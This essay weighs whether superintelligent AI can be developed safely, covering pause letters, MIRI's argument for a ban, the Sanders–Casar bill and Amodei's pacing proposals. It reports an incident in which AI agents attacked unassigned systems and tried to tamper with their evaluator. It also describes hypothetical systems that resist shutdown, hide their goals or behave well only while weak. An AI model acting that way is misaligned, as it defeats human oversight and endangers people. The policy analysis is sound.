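# Can superintelligent AI be developed at the current pace while protecting human rights and survival?

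## The question and how it arose

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No company has shown such a system to the public, but the leading ones describe it as close. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Two months earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had asked his own industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had agreed. Their appeals gave new weight to the older question of whether companies can build superintelligence at their current pace without endangering human survival or human rights.

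Answering this question first requires specifying what is advancing quickly and what would count as protecting people. Both depend on a few technical terms.

### The vocabulary

A chess program already beats every grandmaster, but it cannot draft a contract or plan a drug trial. A superintelligence would outperform grandmasters, lawyers and pharmacologists at their own jobs. The progressive news site Common Dreams gives much the same definition in its account of Wang's post, but includes self-improvement. It is better to keep the two separate, since a system could far surpass people without ever redesigning itself. Wang also wrote of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans, but intelligence has no agreed unit, so the figure is not a measurement.

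An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so which models qualify changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because a system can follow an instruction without doing what was intended, like a child who is told to get the toys off the floor and puts them under the bed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes a worse failure in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) attacked systems that nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. The incident is named after Hugging Face,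 a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. It differs from alignment failure because it can occur even when a system is aligned. Similarly, a toddler with devoted parents is well cared for but cannot overrule them. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI holds that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding.

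The last term is recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round, much as a machinist might use a lathe to make a more precise lathe. The process is "full" when it continues without people. Companies already do the partial version. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He is a developer describing his own industry, and writing code is only one part of AI research, but his account does show why people worry that AI could come to improve itself without them.

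### What can be fast or slow

When people complain about the pace of AI, they usually mean how much more each new model can do than the last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow this growth in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", but he does not want training to stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

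Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence because developers train models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which an inspector can count. OpenAI once wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. But better training methods can raise capability on the same chips, so a cap on hardware would slow the growth of capability without determining its exact pace.

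Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's appeal and added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. This would give schools, employers and courts more time to adjust. It would do much less to prevent accidents inside the laboratory, such as the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of an experiment and involved no customer.

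Finally, "pace" can refer to how much of AI development is done by AI itself. Wang says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on every laboratory to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period after training, during which a model that raises the frontier may not take part in research meant to make its successors more capable, according to the Japanese Mynavi News report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

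The effect of a proposed slowdown depends on what it would slow. A company could freeze its public products, buy no new chips and still gain capability quickly if its models did more and more of the research. Human survival depends most on how fast capability grows compared with people's ability to check it. For rights, deployment often matters more, because a model cannot reject a job applicant or pick a face out of a crowd until an employer or police force uses it.

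### Two tests

"Safe" runs together two standards that a plan for building superintelligence would have to meet.

To pass the survival test, the chance of human extinction or an irreversible loss of control must be acceptably low. Losing control of a system for a week and then regaining it would not count as irreversible. There is no agreed number for "acceptably low", but some published estimates are too high for almost any standard. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to an October 2026 opinion piece in The Jakarta Post. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. These are personal judgements that cannot be checked against a record of past superintelligences. They are better read as a sign of serious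 worry among informed people than as measured frequencies.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and he objects to treating the odds as fixed. If he is right, the survival test applies to a particular course of action, including its speed and safeguards, and the same machine might pass the test if developed at one pace but not at another.

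The rights test is whether people keep their lives, their privacy, their work, equal treatment and a say in how they are governed. AI can fail this test long before it surpasses human abilities. Models learn from data that often reflect social prejudice, and may discriminate against groups already at a disadvantage. According to Common Dreams, existing systems can carry out mass surveillance, manipulate opinion and monitor workplaces.

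AI development could protect human survival and still violate human rights. Suppose that a government acquires a superintelligent system that obeys every order and that officials can switch off whenever they like. They use it to read every message and to identify the organisers of a protest before it begins. Humanity survives, and the officials keep full control of the system. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 Amodei named this kind of danger, repression by autocratic states, alongside AI itself seizing power. Better alignment does not help here and may make things worse, since the system does what its owners intend.

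In August 2026 Altman described a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has any say in what it does to society, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). Such a society need not be a police state, and life in it might be comfortable, but its people would not govern themselves.

A company in a well-run democracy could obey privacy law, check its models for discrimination, compensate the workers it displaces and build only what an elected parliament has approved. Its engineers could also believe, on good grounds, that the next model has a one-in-ten chance of permanently escaping human control. Everyone's rights would be intact day to day, but the company's course would still fail the survival test, and parliament's approval would not reduce the risk.

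This second case is unstable, because if the gamble goes badly, people lose their rights along with everything else. Extinction therefore fails both tests, whereas tyranny may fail only the test of human rights. But the case concerns a decision made before anyone knows how the gamble will end, and it is legally unclear whether exposing people to such a risk already violates their right to life.

A slower pace must meet the same tests. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. If AI leads to cures sooner, delaying it would also mean the deaths of people who could have been saved, so both sides of the argument can appeal to the right to life.

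### From the pause letter to the laboratories' own appeals

The present dispute took shape in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

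The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it did not cover all AI research, or systems already on the market. The letter raised broader concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control of civilisation, and argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. These concerns involve both human rights and survival, although the letter does not separate the two. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but the pause did not happen.

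Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that was much shorter and much easier to sign. Its single sentence called for reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity to be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The Decoder reported at the time that the head of Anthropic had also signed. The statement doesn't mention rights. It also contains no deadline or policy, so a chief executive could sign it and then start a larger training run without contradicting himself.

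That year, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that people around the world should democratically decide the limits within which AI systems operate. The company admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Bengio (2023) brought the strands together in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in October. He treated "rogue AIs", powerful systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not anyone intended the harm, as a threat to both democracy and human existence. He also discussed discrimination by existing systems and proposed that an international network of laboratories develop safe and defensive AI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, publicly rejected both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Bengio acknowledged this split, took it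 as evidence of great uncertainty, and argued that with so much at stake, uncertainty was reason enough for more research into the risks. A critic could accept that conclusion and still train the next model, because it supports more research without requiring a slowdown.

For the next two years, calls for restraint came mainly from outside the companies, including a 2025 statement demanding an outright prohibition. In 2026 the companies' leaders began to make them too. In January Amodei still argued that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misbehaving agents could do. He published a second essay on 30 November,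 the same day that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The people making these appeals know the systems well, but they also have products to sell. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market as its chief executive called for restraint. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang gave the warning without saying that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Still, a commercial motive does not make a warning false. Bengio said in 2023 that researchers also have a reason to dismiss such warnings, because they find it hard to accept that their life's work might do severe harm.

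### Four answers

Some people want to prohibit superintelligence. The ban proposed in the 2025 statement would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to enact a ban.

Others, including Amodei, want to slow AI development without stopping it. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

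Supporters of the current pace argue that superintelligence could benefit medicine, energy and science, and warn that China could build it first if the United States slows down.

The remaining answer is to doubt the premise. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026. She sees the danger in the authoritarian people who control the technology. On that view, the survival test matters little, but the rights test is as urgent as before.

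## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

People who want to prohibit superintelligence usually start from the claim that nobody knows how to build it without killing everyone, so it would not help for the most responsible company to build it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, has argued this for longer than almost anyone. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

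### The argument in four premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training does not let developers choose a system's goals.
2. A system far more capable than people could resist their attempts to correct it.
3. The first serious failure may be the last, because nobody would be in a position to repair it.
4. Nobody has a method that removes the danger.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI does not claim that safe superintelligence is impossible, so its argument supports a ban only while the methods remain this poor.

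The premises matter only if AI can go well past human ability, and MIRI argues for this first. Its best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and played better than any person after three days. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can also give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the growth of the human brain. These points make a ceiling at exactly the human level hard to believe, but they are weaker evidence about how quickly AI would pass that level outside games. AlphaGo Zero could play itself millions of times and learn the result of each game immediately, while a drug trial takes years even if the chemist thinks much faster.

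The first premise follows from how developers make AI models. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's answers score well, rather than writing a goal into the program, and many different goals could lead to the same high-scoring answers. Similarly, an employee who works hard in front of the boss may love the job or only want a promotion, and the boss cannot tell which from the work alone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so gave people a taste for sugar, but people then invented sweeteners that satisfy that taste with no calories.

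The comparison with evolution has limits because developers, unlike evolution, can to a small extent inspect a model, notice a fault and try again. Today's chatbots mostly do what users ask, so training clearly has some influence on what they pursue, but the Hugging Face attack showed that it gives no guarantee. The premise is well supported if it means that developers cannot be sure which goals they have instilled. The evidence is weaker for MIRI's stronger claim that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals.

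A wrong goal need not be hostile. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't prove theorems while it is off. It would also have a reason to seek more computers, which would let it prove more. Whether it would succeed depends on how far it surpasses people and what it can access. Even a much more capable system could fail if it started with few resources, and people start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. That advantage shrinks as companies and governments connect AI to more of what they own. The second premise is close to certain for a system that far surpasses people and has wide access to the world, but much less certain for one that is slightly cleverer than its operators and runs in a sealed building.

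The third premise is that people may be unable to learn from their mistakes with a superintelligence. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators find the faulty part in the wreckage, and airlines replace it across the fleet. An accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to investigate it. Critics can reply that weaker systems will fail first, in serious but survivable ways, as in the Hugging Face attack. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the lessons may not carry over. A system that would lose a conflict with people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. That reason disappears once a system is strong enough to win, so good behaviour from weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. Developers also cannot test for this safely, because a test in which the system really could take over would be as dangerous as the event itself.

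Few people in the industry dispute the fourth premise. Amodei assumes in his appeal to slow down that risk prevention has fallen behind. But the premise describes only the present, so a company can accept it and still expect to find a method before its systems become dangerous.

The argument for prohibition depends most on its third premise, that a single AI failure could end the whole process of finding and fixing faults. In 1910 nobody had a method that removed the danger of flying, and engineers could not foresee every way an aircraft would fail. A ban would still have been a mistake, because each crash killed a few people and the survivors learned from it. If AI fails in the same way, the sensible policy is to proceed carefully and fix faults as they appear, rather than prohibit it. The third premise also has the least direct evidence, since Yudkowsky and Soares have to support it by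 reasoning about systems that do not yet exist.

Someone can support a ban without being as confident as the book's title. Suppose they give the strong version of each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it drops to about 6 percent, but even a 6 percent chance of extinction would fail almost any version of the survival test. These inputs are invented, and the experts' own figures are not much firmer. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that 10 percent within 20 years would be a reasonable number, and as saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50 percent.

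Some veterans of the field reject the argument outright. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect", although he grants that the risks are real and that developers are not taking adequate care. He describes evil as something that can happen to any system, such as a person, company or nation, usually when a struggle over limited resources pushes it out of balance. On this view, there is no reason to treat a superintelligence as evil by nature, and much depends on the circumstances in which people build it.

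That is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine that hates people, but MIRI's argument does not depend on hatred. A superintelligence and humanity would both have uses for the same energy, land and materials, which is the sort of struggle that Goertzel thinks turns systems bad.

### The 2025 statement and its two conditions

Many people who want a ban would not accept all four premises, and the best-known call for one does not require them to. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter two years earlier, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and say that governments should not lift it before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

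Hinton and Bengio signed, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. People who agree on little else also signed, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories include Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Altman and Hassabis, who signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, did not sign this one.

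The preamble mentions the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction, so the statement addresses both the rights test and the survival test. The second condition would matter even if scientists had fully solved the control problem, because the public might still refuse a superintelligence that served only its owners.

But the statement does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. "Broad consensus" might mean 60 percent of experts or 95 percent, and experts such as Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree sharply about the risk. If MIRI's third premise is right and tests on weaker systems reveal little about a superintelligence, scientists cannot reach a consensus by testing. They would need a theory that explains in advance why a system is safe, much as an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it. No such theory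 of AI exists. Supporters of the ban can argue that this is why it is needed, and opponents can argue that it would be permanent in practice.

Amodei objects that stopping would be both infeasible and undesirable. The second objection is weaker against this statement than against a halt to all AI development, because a ban on superintelligence alone would leave companies free to build medical and scientific tools that fall short of it. The world would lose only the benefits that require superintelligence, at least while the ban lasted. Those benefits might be large, but people know the least about them.

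Feasibility is the harder problem, because a ban in one country could move the work to another. Casar has acknowledged objections from the technology industry and elsewhere to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China, Common Dreams reports. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, told the same outlet that China is also worried about existential risk. None of this shows that governments could verify such a deal. But when the head of a leading AI company calls a halt infeasible, part of what makes it infeasible is that companies like his do not intend to stop.

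### Acting before another warning

Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, thinks it would be a mistake to regulate superintelligent AI only after it has hurt people, as governments often do with new technologies. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot is an accident bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. The word "another" implies that there has already been at least one, and the Hugging Face attack fits the description.

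Waiting for a second accident before acting makes sense only if we assume, optimistically, that a survivable accident will come before an unsurvivable one and will frighten the people who can change the law while there is still time to change it. The United States did not respond that way in September 2026. Amodei, Altman and Musk were all asking for more government oversight by then, but Trump told the United Nations that his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A second accident might change his mind, but the response to the first is not encouraging.

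Legislators who act early also risk banning the wrong thing, because they know less now than they will later. Supporters of a ban usually answer that Congress can repeal a needless ban, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. This is a strong argument, although deaths from delayed cures would be irreversible too.

### The bill in Congress

A bill to ban superintelligence is now before the US Congress. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation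 and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The permanent ban departs from the 2025 statement, which describes how a prohibition could end. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, since a later Congress could repeal the law.

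The bill has support from some employees of the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

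The midterm elections of 3 November renewed the push for the bill. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wrote that a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Later that month, after Wang's post about superintelligence, she said that action "can't wait until 2027". Sanders responded to the same post by calling on the new Democratic majority to pass the ban, the pause and a national moratorium on data centres. In March he had drafted a separate bill for the moratorium, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which quotes the 2025 statement's two conditions in its findings.

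Timing is an obstacle to Ansari's second demand. Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

If Congress passed a ban, President Trump could veto it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. Even if every Democrat backed the ban, it would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats are not united behind it. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a milder bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. A federal ban is therefore very unlikely while Trump is president,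 unless he changes his position.

### Saying in law what may not be built

Drafting the ban is difficult even without a hostile president, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The first outline of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have tried to apply that to chatbots already on sale, which translate, write code and summarise contracts about as well as many professionals. Within three weeks, by 23 September, the sponsors had changed the definition to require that a system exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

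Dropping "match" helps, but the new wording still doesn't specify which humans the system must exceed. AI could beat the average adult at most things long before it beat the best specialists. There is also no agreed list of domains for determining what counts as "most". No inspector could safely let a system demonstrate the capability to disempower humanity, so the department would have to rely on expert predictions. Trump has meanwhile ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". If both his order and the bill took effect, one federal department would be banning superintelligence while others used nearly the same term for routine software, such as mail-sorting systems.

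The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning dangerous traits that might appear on the way to superintelligence. Roll Call lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. A Hong Kong report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, adds the ability to evade shutdown commands, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursively improve itself. It also says the bill would ban owning or funding such systems, as well as developing or deploying them.

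The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is largely right. Any chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, and OpenAI's agents have already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. The sponsors might answer that they want such systems off the market. That position is coherent, but they should then defend the bill as a ban on some existing AI as well as on possible future systems. A narrower bill could ban only systems that actually deceive their operators or evade shutdown, rather than all systems capable of doing so.

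The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has a more general reply to worries about definitions, relayed in Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right about the laws. Medicines regulators, for example, decide case by case what counts as "safe". But a company that misjudges a medicines regulator usually loses an approval, whereas individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of this bill could face up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The bill's vague definition would be easier to defend if the department first had to rule that a system met it, and only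 people who carried on after the ruling faced prison.

The sponsors based the temporary pause on something an inspector can count, the number of operations used to train a system. The pause would apply at 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion calculations) or more, and the department's head would adjust the figure every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, so the pause would cover the kind of model that companies were already selling in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need some 40 years to reach the bill's threshold. Both limits would catch today's large training runs, but the lower one is also meant to guard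 against someone finding a way to build a dangerous system with far less computing power.

### What would stay legal

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The definition does exclude most specialised software. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can outperform every biologist at that task without exceeding people across most domains. Specialised programs also tend to need far less computing power than the largest general models, so the pause would not apply to most of them. However, a tool that could help someone design a biological weapon might count as having a precursor characteristic, however narrow it was, and some of the most useful models in biology could fall into that category.

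The bill would stop companies from deploying unreleased systems above the threshold during the pause. General chatbots already on the market could apparently stay there if they had none of the banned traits, but their developers could not modify them or fine-tune them (train them further). Read literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a released chatbot to repair a dangerous fault. The drafters presumably did not intend that, and an exception for safety repairs would fix it.

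After the pause, companies could build advanced systems again if they obtained a charter from the new department, and they would need separate approval before releasing each model (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). For everything between a protein program and a superintelligence, the bill would eventually work as a licensing scheme, and the department's rules would determine how much AI remained lawful.

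## The case for building it more slowly

People who want to slow AI down accept much of the argument for banning superintelligence. They agree that nobody yet has a reliable way to control such a system and that competition tempts companies to hurry. But they disagree with MIRI about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. If the faults of today's models resemble those of later ones, and development is slow enough, researchers can find and fix many of them before the stakes become too high.

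The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which developers reach a specified level of capability, in one country or worldwide. This definition makes it easier to compare proposals by how many days each would add before developers reach that level, and what people would do with those days.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI down (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Of the signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of that day's list saved by the GitHub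 user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

They asked the US government to help countries prepare the means to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone can support this without thinking that AI is already being developed too fast.

This caution helped attract senior people. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, who holds the same post at Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The others may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. The letter is therefore good evidence that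 many leading researchers are worried, but weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

Some signatories went further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company would stop alone, so they had to coordinate to survive. A Google DeepMind employee who signed as Xerxes pointed out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

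Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz replied that blunter wording would have reduced the number of signatures. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the letter is not binding on its signatories.

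Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier systems and selectively releasing them, with few rules and little transparency. Officials could therefore delay a model, but companies had no public standard for getting it released.

Some employees wanted more than preparation. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, who had also recently left the company's safety team, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" and that he would work on independent evaluations from outside. Warnings from people who have just given up jobs at the company are harder to dismiss as marketing, though their departures do not prove that superintelligence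 is near or dangerous.

### Why Amodei wants time now

Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days after Coxon resigned. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world, and could not deceive or cheat much. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

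He thinks today's models are worth studying because they can do harm. They work as agents, and some misbehave, as in the Hugging Face attack, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. According to The Indian Express, his uses for the extra time would include more careful operations, better testing and interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model. He also thinks time is short. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

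If researchers learn little from models until the models are dangerous, the best time to slow down is when models are dangerous enough to learn from but still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how long that period lasts, and faster progress shortens it. Someone who worries about missing it should therefore prefer to slow down too early rather than too late.

Amodei's case depends on enough of the lessons from weak systems carrying over to strong ones, which MIRI doubts. It seems plausible that lessons about ordinary faults, such as a training method that rewards cheating, will carry over. This is much less certain for a system that can detect when people are testing it and has a reason to hide its goals.

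### Three steps and five principles

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help with this step, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

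Embedded evaluators come first because the other steps depend on trust. An evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot tell whether the company skipped a safety check during training. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

His November essay turned from what companies might agree on to what the law should require. Mynavi News sets out the five principles, which would apply to companies that develop models at or near the frontier:

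1. Companies must assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party must test and audit the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones.
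5. The authorities can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without safeguards to match.

The first two principles would fill a gap left by laws that cover only released products. Such laws don't cover a model that causes damage while it is still inside the laboratory, which is how the Hugging Face attack began.

Mowshowitz supports both principles but doubts that they would have much effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that gives the public very little information. He also notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. An agency with the power to block a model could impose those consequences, but only if it had the expertise and courage to use that power.

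The fourth principle's waiting period ends on a fixed date unless the agency extends it, even if researchers have learned nothing in the meantime. The fifth principle's capability threshold stays in place until the company shows that its safeguards are good enough, which might take a week or ten years. The threshold is therefore closer to Amodei's stated aim of letting safety work keep up, but it is much harder to put into law because somebody has to decide which capabilities count and which safeguards match them.

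Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would also keep companies liable for damage even if they complied with the new rules. This matters for the rights test because a patient whose records an AI agent leaked could still sue the agent's developer, and a certificate from the regulator would not end the case.

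### What a waiting period would buy

We can estimate how much the fourth principle would slow development. Suppose a company takes 90 days to develop each generation of models and makes no progress during the waiting period. Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would then lengthen the cycle by 16 percent, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law by 67 to 100 percent.

| Waiting period | Added to a 90-day cycle | Total over six generations | Most generations possible in a year |
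|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 67% | 360 days (about 12 months) | 6 |
| 90 days | 100% | 540 days (about 18 months) | 4 |

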